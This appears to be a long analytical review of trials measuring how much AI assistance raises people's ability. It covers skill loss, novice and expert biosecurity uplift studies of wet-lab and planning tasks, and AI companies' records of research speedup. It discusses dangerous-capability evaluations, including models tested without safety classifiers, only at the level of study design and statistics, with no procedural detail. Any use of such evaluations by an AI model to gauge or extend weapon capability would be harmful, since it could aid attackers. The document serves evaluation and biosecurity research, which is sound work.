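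Nearly all these participants were students or people learning something new. An expert with fifteen years' experience may lose little skill in six months, or may lose mainly the skills needed in the rare cases when the assistant fails. The trials provide little evidence about either possibility, but they do show that a study of experts needs unaided tests on unfamiliar problems as well as routine ones.

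Lost skill might also be hard to recover. Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, models the ability to deal with new problems as a stock, z, between 0 and 1, that grows when people explore for themselves and shrinks when they don't:

change in z = η·s·z²·(1 − z) − ρ·(1 − s)·z

In this benchmark version from the paper, s is how much people explore, η is how fast exploring builds ability, and ρ is how fast unused ability decays. Because of the z², people with little ability left gain little from each hour of exploring. If AI replaces enough exploring for long enough, z can fall so low that it keeps falling even after the AI is gone.

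The model has no data behind it, and its own example is less alarming than the mechanism suggests. With η = 4, ρ = 1 and exploring restored to its original level of s = 0.85, ability recovers by itself unless it has dropped from a normal level of about 0.95 to below about 0.05, which would mean losing nearly all of it. Other values would put the threshold higher, and only measurement could show which are realistic. A trial could cheaply test whether ability recovers by examining people without AI twice, once on the day they lose it and again after a month or two of working unaided.

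## What have biosecurity trials with novices shown?

Firms usually give AI to people who can already do the job, but biosecurity researchers worry that novices might use it to pick up laboratory skills that normally take years of training. Biosecurity trials recruit novices, give some of them AI, and compare how many in each group succeed at harmless tasks that require similar skills.

AI companies used to rely on written tests, reasoning that a model that knew less biology than experts seemed unlikely to turn a novice into an expert. That argument stopped working in 2025, when OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) then found that every AI agent tested beat the median expert on three computer-based biology tasks.

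A model's high test score still doesn't show that a person can do more with it. Experts write the test questions in precise technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or recognize a wrong answer. Early studies with people mostly asked them for written plans, and even a good plan doesn't show that its author could carry it out. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes two of these studies, by OpenAI and RAND, and neither found that AI gave a significant benefit over the internet.

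### The Active Site trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test in a real laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, they brought 153 people with little laboratory experience to a site in Massachusetts for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other 77 had the internet plus the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the usual safety classifiers.

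All participants had four hours of training in using AI before they were assigned to a group. They then received goals and a fully equipped laboratory, but no instructions and no help from staff. They attempted five tasks with low-risk materials. Three of these formed a "core" sequence that models the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main outcome, registered in advance, was success at all three. The people who assessed the samples didn't know which participants had access to AI.

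The percentages by task come from the summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial.

| Task | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
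| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| **All three core tasks** | **5.2%** | **6.6%** | **0.79 (0.24 to 2.62)** |

The bottom row compares four people with five. AI users did better on four of the five tasks, but every interval includes 1, the value for no effect. The best evidence of a benefit is in cell culture, where AI users succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of AI users succeeded at cell culture, compared with 62.5% of the others. That difference is statistically significant, but excluding the people who dropped out could have biased it.

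Hong and colleagues also split the last four tasks into 22 smaller steps, and at 21 of them, more AI users than non-users finished the step. This is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be, because someone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also completed the first four. If a few more people in one group get started, that group can be ahead at every step.

Compliance was good. Only two people in the AI group never used AI, both of whom left within 48 hours, and four in the internet group reported using AI occasionally. Assignment therefore changed whether about 92% of people used AI at all, so low take-up can't have hidden a large effect, as it could have in the Copilot trials. AI users sent an average of 23 prompts a day, though 40% never uploaded an image. Heavier users did no better at cell culture, but that comparison is imprecise, and people who were struggling may have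 asked more questions.

### Why the null result could hide a useful benefit

Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Because so few people in either group succeeded, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By the usual power calculation, detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would take about 320 people in each group, four times as many as the trial had.

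The result does count against a very large benefit, since the trial's interval for the difference runs from a loss of 10 percentage points to a gain of 7. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters and specialists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was that 12% would succeed without AI and 27% with it, a gain of 15 points. Virologists were furthest off, expecting 30% without AI and 40% with it.

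To get more out of the data, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one model after seeing how few people had finished. In outline:

log-odds of success = difficulty of the task + skill of the person + effect of AI on that task

The model treats AI's effects on the five tasks as draws from a single distribution, so the estimate for a task with few successes also uses data from the other tasks. The model's estimate is that AI makes success at a "typical" task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 86% probability that the effect is positive.

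This is a reasonable best guess if AI helps in much the same way throughout. If AI is good at explaining routine steps but bad at choosing materials, an average over five tasks doesn't describe its effect on either. Five tasks are also too few to show much about how the effect varies between tasks, so the interval for a new task depends partly on the researchers' starting assumptions. The tasks also weren't independent, because people could attempt virus production only after keeping cells alive, so failure at one task could cause failure at another.

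### A much larger gain on computer tasks

The same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported a far larger effect. The team, mostly from the company Scale AI and the nonprofit SecureBio, gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy was about 5% for people with only the internet and just over 17% for people with AI, or roughly 3.4 times as high. The paper describes people with AI as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds.

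On a virology test, novices with AI scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for novices without it and 22.2% for experts. Novices with AI also beat the experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

Yet the AI often did better alone. On a molecular biology test, it scored 49.2% by itself, while novices using it scored 25.3%. Zhang and colleagues think people may have trusted it too little. The AI's performance alone also suggests why the effect was so much larger than in the laboratory. Novices can submit the model's answer on a written test without understanding it, so part of the 4.16 is the model's own score, but in the laboratory they have to act on the answer.

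AI gave no advantage on one long virology problem, where people without it scored 58% and people with it scored 53%. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, and they suspect this removed the need to search for it. If so, some of AI's benefit elsewhere came from help with finding information. But this problem was also affected by a missing section of the instructions and by models refusing to answer, so its results are weak evidence for any conclusion.

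The design was also weaker than Active Site's. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds took most of the written tests, alternating between working with and without AI in a fixed order. Comparing each person's results with and without AI removes the effect of lasting differences in ability, but ten people can't represent novices in general, however many questions they answer. For the coding and longer problems, the researchers randomly assigned another 47 people with programming experience to a condition, and most did one problem each.

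### Ten people at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier, even smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The researchers randomly split ten employees with no laboratory experience into two groups of five, one with the internet and the other with the internet plus ChatGPT o1. The task was a routine three-day procedure with bacteria.

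Three of the five people with AI finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without. If AI had no effect, a gap at least that large in its favour would occur about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, four people with AI and three without had finished. But staff had offered expert help to anyone who was stuck, and more people without AI had failed the first time, so the second-attempt results may partly reflect that help.

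Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that such studies shouldn't aim for statistical significance, because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation and success is too hard to measure. They would prefer researchers to record in detail where people go wrong, which an average success rate wouldn't show. In early sessions, for example, a version of ChatGPT with voice and video told people to press red buttons that their equipment didn't have.

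The argument makes a convincing case for better records but a less convincing one against testing. Watching five people struggle with bad advice doesn't show whether they would have struggled less without it. Showing that requires a comparison group large enough to rule out luck. Under the proposed rule of thumb for sample size, a study needs about 100 people with AI if a determined attacker has a 1% chance of giving up after each failure. This is also odd, because how readily someone gives up has no necessary connection with how often AI helps.

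### Hands-on skill or bad advice?

Many people took the Active Site result as evidence that biology depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill learned by doing. Consistent with this, both groups of participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show a technique that text can only describe. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on the two February studies, concludes that the mental barriers to dangerous biology are breaking down faster than the physical ones.

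Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) give a reason to doubt that division in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* With colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, they re-examined the AI group's conversations and notebooks from the cloning task, which begins with a planning stage that people can do entirely on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people as choosing the right materials, but many of them had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. By the new count, only 29 people started the practical work with a plan that could have succeeded.

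| | Original count | New count |
|---|---|---|
| Started practical work with a workable plan | 56 | 29 |
| Succeeded at the task | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate at the practical stage | 21% | 41% |

Much of what looked like clumsiness was therefore bad planning, often based on the AI's advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written prompts better.

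The 41% is probably too high for the group as a whole, since people who planned well may also have been better with their hands. More than half of those with a workable plan still failed, so lack of practical skill remained an obstacle. The counts also cover only the AI group, so they show where people failed but not whether they failed more or less often than they would have with the internet. A model that gives better answers to old questions hasn't yet been shown to help a new group of novices, who would have to ask those questions and follow the advice.

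*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and SecureBio colleagues, 2026) argues that inexperience is a weak protection because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports this, since 55% of people using only the internet succeeded at cell culture. But the claim is about what novices can already do, not about uplift. If novices could do the work without AI, the danger would be greater and the uplift smaller.

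### Would a determined attacker gain more?

Random assignment made the two groups at Active Site comparable, but it didn't make them resemble attackers. The participants lived around Boston and could spare 20 hours a week all summer. Most were undergraduates, half of them in biological fields. Those who took a reasoning test averaged about 115, compared with a population average of 100, and higher scorers were more likely to succeed at cell culture. The general public would probably do worse, though Hong and colleagues found no sign that AI's benefit depended on reasoning ability.

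A determined attacker might learn to use AI much better than someone with four hours of training. Luca Righetti of METR, who helped to run the trial, points out that it measured the model and its users together, and that many users may have been slow to learn. It can also take months for other developers to build tools that make a model more useful. On the other hand, participants didn't have to obtain equipment and materials or join the separate tasks into one project, as an attacker would. Righetti thinks nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate the real effect.

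Eight weeks is long for a trial in this field, but more practice could change the result in either direction. In cell culture, where most people succeeded, the internet group might have caught up with the AI group. In cloning, most people in both groups were still far from finishing, so a benefit might have appeared later. Between the second week and the eighth, AI users came to see AI as less helpful, while people without it grew more convinced that it would have helped.

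The shared laboratory affects what the trial measured. The two groups worked in separate spaces, so anyone who learned from a neighbour learned from someone with the same access to AI. If that happened often, the comparison is closer to a whole-team effect than to a direct effect. Any difference between the two spaces would also count as an effect of AI. Participants were supposed to work independently, which limits both problems. At Los Alamos, the researchers kept people apart because they were concerned with lone attackers, and they note that threats from groups need a different study.

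The models used in the trial are long out of date. Four new frontier models came out while it was running, and participants had GPT-5 for only the last two weeks. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, so Righetti suggests running such trials perhaps twice a year instead of for every new model.

More recent work doesn't fill the gap. In November 2026, the developer Reflection published a small trial in its *Beam Model Technical Report*. Novices wrote plans with either its Beam model or a rival, Kimi K3, and those using Beam scored lower. This comparison helps show whether releasing Beam adds to the existing danger, but not how much either model helps novices beyond what the internet already offers. Nobody tested the plans in a laboratory, though Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday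 wet-lab science*, from the same month, introduces 100 tasks on interpreting raw experimental data, but it tests AI agents rather than people using them.

After seeing the 2025 results, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected 7% of the AI group to complete the core tasks if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. A trial of the same size would be too small to distinguish either figure from the 5.2% observed in 2025. A repeat would need far more participants, or a main outcome that more of them can achieve.

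## What have biosecurity trials with experts and small teams shown?

Many novices in the Active Site trial began laboratory work with plans that couldn't succeed, often because they had followed bad advice from the AI. A trained biologist is more likely to recognize that the advice is bad, and a team can combine a biologist with someone skilled at using AI. A model could therefore become dangerous in the hands of experts or teams well before it makes much difference to a beginner working alone.

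### Experts or novices?

One reason to study experts is that they already know what to ask and can use a new capability before beginners can, so trials with them should give an earlier warning. Some past attackers also had scientific training. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, had members with graduate degrees in science. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) attributes the failure of the cult's biological attacks to a poor understanding of the bacterium it was using. An assistant that fills one such gap might help a trained group more than general advice helps a novice.

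The case for studying novices is that there are far more of them. For any group of people,

extra successful attacks = number of people × share who would try × rise in their chance of success

Suppose a country has 1,000 untrained people for every trained biologist, and the same small share of each group would attempt an attack. Raising the biologists' chance of success from 10% to 20% would then add as many successful attacks as raising the novices' chance from zero to 0.01%. No trial could detect a rise that small, so a null result among novices offers limited reassurance. But the calculation ignores how much damage each attack would do, and nobody knows whether the two groups are equally likely to try. Trials with experts give better early warning, but they can't show how many more people a model would make capable of carrying out an attack.

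Anthropic has one threshold for people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, who want to make a known weapon, and a second for well-resourced teams that want to develop a new one. According to the September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (a document published with a new model), a model reaches the second threshold if it could replace the world-leading specialist such a team would otherwise have to recruit. That calls for a different baseline, because the team with AI has to match a team with the specialist, not just beat a team without AI.

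### RAND's twelve teams

In 2023, RAND formed 12 "red cells" of three researchers each, who played attackers and wrote plans. Three cells worked on each of four scenarios. In each scenario, one cell had only the internet, and the other two also had one of two unnamed language models. RAND assigned the cells at random and gave them seven weeks, with at most 80 hours per person. Since each cell shared its access, the comparison estimates the whole-team effect for a team of three.

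Eight specialists, four in biology and four in security, scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless), discussed their disagreements in person and then scored the plans again. The overall score was √(biological score × operational score), so a plan that was strong in one respect and weak in the other scored poorly.

| Scenario | Internet only | With model A | With model B |
|---|---|---|---|
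| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| **Average** | **3.52** | **3.64** | **2.96** |

The eight cells with AI averaged 3.30, 0.22 points lower than the four without it (p = 0.64). The specialists considered none of the plans satisfactory.

Twelve cells are too few to show much. When the two arms differ in size, the formula for the smallest difference a trial can reliably detect becomes

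2.8 × √(1/4 + 1/8) = 1.7 standard deviations

Splitting the cells six and six would have lowered this only to 1.6. Scores varied by about 0.9 points among cells with the same kind of access, so AI would have had to change the average by around 1.5 points for the trial to detect it reliably. Mouton and colleagues say the trial could have detected about 1.0 point, but that is roughly the smallest observed gap that would have counted as significant, and the trial would miss a true effect of that size about half the time.

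The published scores imply a 95% interval from about 1.2 points worse with AI to 0.8 points better. This is evidence against a large benefit from the models of 2023, but a smaller, useful benefit remains possible. Mouton and colleagues go further and conclude that planning such an attack was beyond those models' capabilities. They base this mainly on the low scores and on the chat records, in which model A often refused to answer and users of model B lost time checking its answers.

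They also estimate that detecting a difference of 0.22 points would take a trial ten times as large. But precision improves only with the square root of the sample size, so if the original 12 cells could detect a difference of 1.0 point, as they report, detecting 0.22 would take about (1.0 ÷ 0.22)² ≈ 21 times as many cells. Even the original trial could use up to 2,880 hours of researchers' time, which helps explain why trials with teams are rare.

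### Was it the AI or the people in the cell?

RAND suggested that each cell have a strategist, a biologist and someone who knew language models, but members still differed in skill and approach. With only four cells in the comparison group, random assignment can easily leave such differences unbalanced, and one unusual cell can change the result a lot. The internet-only cell in scenario 4 spent the first page of its plan disputing the scenario, and Mouton and colleagues suspect it underperformed. Without scenario 4, the cells with AI would have scored nearly 0.6 points below the internet-only cells, instead of 0.22.

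RAND also ran three cells with a different make-up, all on scenario 3 and all with AI. Two had little experience with either biology or language models, and they scored 2.12 and 1.25. The third was highly experienced with language models and scored 5.24, the highest of all 15 cells. Mouton and colleagues conclude that who was in a cell probably mattered more than whether it had AI.

They may well be right, but the extra cells don't clearly show it. RAND added the third cell after seeing others struggle to get useful help. Only four specialists scored that cell's plan, and they skipped the formal discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Judging by the chat records, the cell's members also seem to have done well by reading published research carefully, not by using the model.

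These cells also do not show whether AI helps some kinds of team more than others, because none of them had a counterpart without AI. An inexperienced cell that scores 1.25 with AI might have scored 1.0 or 2.5 without it.

### OpenAI's experts and students

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial in which people worked alone. The participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half of each group also had GPT-4. Participants answered five written tasks in a supervised session of up to five hours, and graders who didn't know who had GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 10.

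With GPT-4, experts scored 0.88 points higher on accuracy and students scored 0.25 points higher. Completeness scores were 0.82 points higher for experts and 0.41 higher for students, although OpenAI notes that this may partly reflect how much people wrote down, since language models tend to give long answers. People with GPT-4 weren't any faster.

OpenAI reported that none of the differences was statistically significant, but that conclusion depends on a disputed correction. Running many tests at the 5% level produces some false alarms, so the Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. If OpenAI counted every combination of five measures, five tasks and two groups, it ran 50 tests, and each result needed a p-value below 0.001 (0.05 ÷ 50). With 25 people per arm, the smallest gain a test can reliably detect is about 0.8 standard deviations at the 5% threshold and more than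 1.1 at the stricter one.

OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had been the only outcome tested. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that this was the right test because the study was about whether AI makes people more accurate. He has a good point, since the correction for multiple tests guards against picking out a lucky result from a long list, and overall accuracy was an obvious question to ask from the start. But OpenAI doesn't report having chosen total accuracy as the main outcome beforehand, so the result is only suggestive. Marcus called for a repeat with more experts and a single test registered in advance.

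His other statistical arguments are weaker. He points out that experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, which would happen by luck once in 32 times if each task were a coin flip. However, the same people did all five tasks, so if the group with GPT-4 happened to have stronger biologists, it would tend to lead on every one. He also notes that on one task, four of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached a high score, compared with one of 25 without it. If GPT-4 made no difference, a split at least that favourable to it would occur about 17% of the time.

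OpenAI agrees with its critics that missing a real danger may be much worse than a false alarm, so a strict threshold is an odd choice for a warning system. But Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, cautions that even "mild uplift" may overstate the result, because the trial tested whether people could find information, not whether they could make anything.

Experts gained 0.88 points with GPT-4 and students gained 0.25, but OpenAI didn't test the 0.63-point difference and declined to draw strong conclusions from it. If each gain had a standard error of 0.4, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.4² + 0.4²) = 0.57, so a difference of 0.63 could easily be chance.

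The two groups also used different models. The experts had a research version of GPT-4 that answered questions the public version would refuse, while the students had the public version and spent time dealing with refusals. Even a larger trial of this design couldn't show whether expertise or the model explained the gap. Testing that would require giving both versions to both groups.

### Anthropic's trials with biologists

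For some time, few other developers published trials with people. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists Anthropic as the only one of seven AI companies with such a trial as of July 2025. Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan, using either basic internet resources alone or those resources plus a version of Claude without safeguards.

Anthropic's later trials recruited biologists with doctorates but no experience of weapons or biodefence. According to its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), Anthropic gave them 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult, published virology procedure. Graders scored the protocols on a 96-point scale and checked for 18 critical errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

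| Who wrote the protocols | Number | Average critical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview alone | 5 | 4.0 |

Biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than six biologists who had only the internet. According to accounts of the card's chart, the Mythos Preview group averaged 0.64 of the available points. The accounts differ on whether the internet-only average was 0.37 or 0.27, perhaps because the chart includes two comparison groups. The uplift would be 1.7-fold if the average was 0.37 and 2.4-fold if it was 0.27.

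The same six people served as the comparison group for both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Sharing a comparison group is a normal way to save effort if researchers recruit everyone together and assign them at random. But if those six happened to be weak, both models would look better than they are. And if a company recruits people later to test a new model, those people could not have been assigned to the old comparison group, so random assignment no longer makes the groups comparable.

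The Opus 4.5 trial had its own comparison group of 11, and its participants could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three. This may be why people with Opus 4.5 made fewer critical errors than people with the newer Opus 4.6. With ten people in each Opus group, the difference could also be due to chance.

| | RAND | OpenAI, experts | Anthropic, Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| With AI / without | 8 / 4 teams | 25 / 25 people | 12 / 6 people |
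| Random assignment | Yes | Yes | Not reported |
| Graders unaware of who had AI | Not reported | Yes | Not reported |
| Smallest reliably detectable effect, standard deviations | 1.7 | 0.8 | 1.4 |

Small trials also tend to overestimate the effects they detect. With 12 people in one group and six in the other, a difference has to be at least about one standard deviation to be statistically significant. If the true effect is half that, any significant estimate will be at least roughly double the true effect.

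Mythos Preview alone did about as well as the biologists who used it. Some of the measured uplift may therefore reflect what the model can do without them, as in Zhang and colleagues' trial with novices.

The average number of errors is also a poor guide to whether a protocol will work, since one critical error is enough to ruin it. If all 18 possible errors were equally likely and independent, an average of 6.6 errors would mean that about 0.03% of protocols had none, and an average of 4.3 would mean about 0.7%. At an average of 1.8, the level below which Anthropic would be concerned, the share would be about 15%. Real errors aren't independent, so these figures are only illustrative, but a modest fall in the average can mean a large relative rise in the number of flawless protocols. None of the participants produced a complete protocol, and the best had two critical errors.

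In a second trial on the same card, ten biologists each used Mythos Preview to write a plan for a severe biological scenario. The card doesn't mention a comparison group. Graders judged how much the model had helped, but they had to guess what each biologist would have written without it.

The same problem affects the ratings that Anthropic collects from expert testers, who score a model's "uplift" from 0 to 4. Biology experts gave both Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.1 a median rating of 2, which means that the model saves an expert meaningful time. In June 2026, Anthropic nevertheless judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That may be correct, but the ratings are experts' opinions and do not measure uplift.

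In all these trials, the participants' final product is a document. As of May 2026, nobody seems to have published a trial in which experienced biologists do laboratory work with and without AI, and none appears to have come out since. Anthropic says it is supporting longer studies of laboratory skills and tacit knowledge. Without such results, it is unclear whether experts would gain more in the laboratory than the novices at Active Site did, or whether they already know most of what the AI could tell them.

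### What individual scores can show about a team

In a small exercise reported in Anthropic's September 2026 card, five biologists with doctorates each worked with an AI specialist for 16 hours on protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two specialized in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The plant disease specialists' teams scored slightly higher, but graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

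Anthropic and Frontier Design Group, which ran the exercise together, conclude that AI largely closed the gap in expertise. But every team had AI, so the exercise doesn't show how large the gap would have been without it. With two teams in one group and three in the other, the exercise could also have detected only a very large difference. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but the developers in METR's study were also sure that AI had helped them when it had slowed them down. A better test would also include specialist and generalist teams without AI, then compare the gap between specialists and generalists with and without it.

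Most of the other trials tested individuals, whose scores can mislead about how a team would perform if it divided the work. Suppose a hypothetical project needs both biology and logistics and is scored like RAND's plans, as the square root of the product of the two scores. Ana scores 6 in biology and 2 in logistics, while Ben scores 2 in biology and 6 in logistics. Each would score about 3.5 alone, but together they would score 6 because each would do the part they're better at.

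| | Without AI | AI raises each person's weak subject from 2 to 4 | AI raises each person's strong subject from 6 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana or Ben alone | √(6 × 2) = 3.5 | √(6 × 4) = 4.9 | √(7 × 2) = 3.7 |
| Ana and Ben together | √(6 × 6) = 6.0 | √(6 × 6) = 6.0 | √(7 × 7) = 7.0 |

If AI fills gaps in people's knowledge, individuals in a trial gain 1.4 points, but the pair gains nothing because each member already covers the other's weakness. If AI makes experts better at their own specialty, individuals gain only 0.2 or 0.3 points, while the pair gains 1 point. The example leaves out the time people spend coordinating and their chance to catch each other's mistakes, either of which could change the result.

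RAND's scores show how much the weaker part of a plan can lower its overall score. In scenario 3, the cell with model A scored 4.50 for operations, compared with 3.00 for the cell without AI. But it scored only 1.25 for biology, compared with 4.25, so its overall score was 2.37 instead of 3.57. To predict what AI would do for a particular team, researchers need to know which skills the team already has and how much AI improves each one. Trials can help measure those improvements if they publish separate scores for each skill, not just an average for the whole plan.

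## Can an AI company's own records show how much AI speeds up its researchers?

If AI speeds up the researchers who build the next AI, progress could keep accelerating, so forecasts and safety policies depend on the size of this effect. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that measuring it requires direct evidence from inside AI companies, because public benchmarks can't reveal it. Anthropic and OpenAI now publish some of that evidence, but nearly all of it is observational, meaning that it describes work done with AI but includes no comparable group of researchers working without it.

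### How much code does Claude write?

Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September, and each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese news report on the filing.

The 90% figure is compatible with no speedup. An engineer who used to write 100 lines of code a day might now write 10 while Claude writes 90, leaving the total unchanged. Claude's share would also be 90% if she still wrote 100 lines and Claude added 900.

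The 45-fold increase rules out the first case, but it doesn't show what the same engineers would have achieved in 2026 without Claude. Code volume probably overstates the gain, because people ask for more code when it takes almost no effort to get. In October 2025, Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, guessed that engineers whose code was 90% AI-written would be less than twice as productive, since much of the extra code would have little value. Engineers already had AI assistants in 2024, which creates a smaller bias toward understating the gain.

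### From a faster task to a faster project

Even if all the code were useful, writing code is only part of research. Suppose a project takes 100 days, half of them on work that AI makes ten times faster. That half shrinks from 50 days to 5, and the other 50 days stay as they were. The project now takes 55 days, which makes it about 1.8 times faster, not ten times. In general,

project speedup = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f/s)

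where f is the share of time that AI speeds up, measured before anyone had AI, and s is the speedup on that share.

| Share of time AI speeds up | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 10 |

The share of time spent on the work that AI accelerates must be measured before AI is introduced, because the speedup shrinks it. In the 55-day project, that work takes up only 9% of the time, and an analyst who used that figure would calculate a speedup of 1.09.

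The formula also assumes that people carry out the same project in the same way. Researchers with cheap code may instead run ten quick experiments rather than spend a week working out which one to run. In a note that METR (2026) published in July, Thomas Kwa allowed for this kind of substitution. He started from an earlier Anthropic figure, an eightfold rise in code, and assumed that the new code was as good as the old and that researchers used to spend half their time coding:

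research output = (rise in code)^0.5 = 8^0.5 = 2.8

The same formula turns a 45-fold rise into a 6.7-fold one. Kwa says that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

One reader of his post pointed out that if research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, and people wrote only the code they needed, code output could never more than double, because the other half of the job would take as long as before. An eightfold rise therefore means either that extra code can replace some of the other work, as Kwa assumes, or that people are producing a lot of code they don't need. The disagreement depends on which is true, and line counts don't show that. Another commenter reports testing more product ideas with AI but finding good ones about as often as before, which suggests that more code may not lead to more good ideas.

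### The tasks that staff hand over

OpenAI counts completed tasks as well as code, and groups the tasks by estimates of how long a person would need. In the November instalment of its *Research acceleration* (2026), it estimated that agents working without human help completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks researchers gave them in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

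Better agents would raise these rates, but so could a change in which tasks people delegate. OpenAI's estimated success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. A hypothetical company that delegated only these two kinds of task could raise its overall rate by delegating a larger share of monitoring, even if its agents did not improve.

| | Monitoring, share of tasks | Success at monitoring | Success at serving code | Overall success |
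|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 79% | 25% | 30% |
| Same agents, more monitoring | 40% | 79% | 25% | 47% |
| Better agents, less monitoring | 10% | 90% | 40% | 45% |

Overall success rises by half from the first row to the second, although the agents haven't improved. It then falls slightly in the third row, although they have improved a lot.

The mix of tasks that OpenAI gives its agents seems to be shifting in ways that would affect the success rate in opposite directions. The September instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a notable increase in the use of agents to monitor runs, which would raise the rate, and growing delegation of longer, higher-level work, which would lower it. Grouping tasks by length solves only part of the problem, since one three-hour task can be much harder than another. OpenAI could apply October's success rates to March's mix of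 tasks, but it would learn more by giving October's agents a fixed sample of the March tasks.

The task outcomes are uncertain too. In September, OpenAI used an AI classifier to label each task a success or failure, and left out the tasks the classifier couldn't label. If the omitted tasks were mostly failures, the published success rates are too high.

A success rate also doesn't measure speedup. Suppose a task takes three hours by hand, and briefing an agent and checking its work takes half an hour. If the agent succeeds 46% of the time and the researcher has to redo its failures from scratch, the expected time is 0.5 + 0.54 × 3 = 2.1 hours, making the researcher 1.4 times as fast. At March's 23% success rate, the researcher would have been less than 1.1 times as fast. The missing comparison is between the time researchers now spend on these tasks, including briefing, checking and repairs,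 and the time the same tasks would have taken them without agents.

OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August than in any other month since January 2025. Use of its coding agent, Codex, rose over the same period, but OpenAI points out that its computing power also grew a lot, which would allow more experiments even without agents.

Researchers now post fewer questions in the company's internal help channel. Attendance has fallen at several teams' troubleshooting office hours, and one team has stopped holding them. If agents are answering those questions, part of the benefit goes to the colleagues who used to answer them, which task success rates don't measure.

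### Who leads the research?

Anthropic has also estimated the share of its research and development that Claude leads. The estimate was 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February, though people still supervised the work. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* bases these estimates on ratings by the company's own models. Campbell (2026) reported the August figure in September, in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

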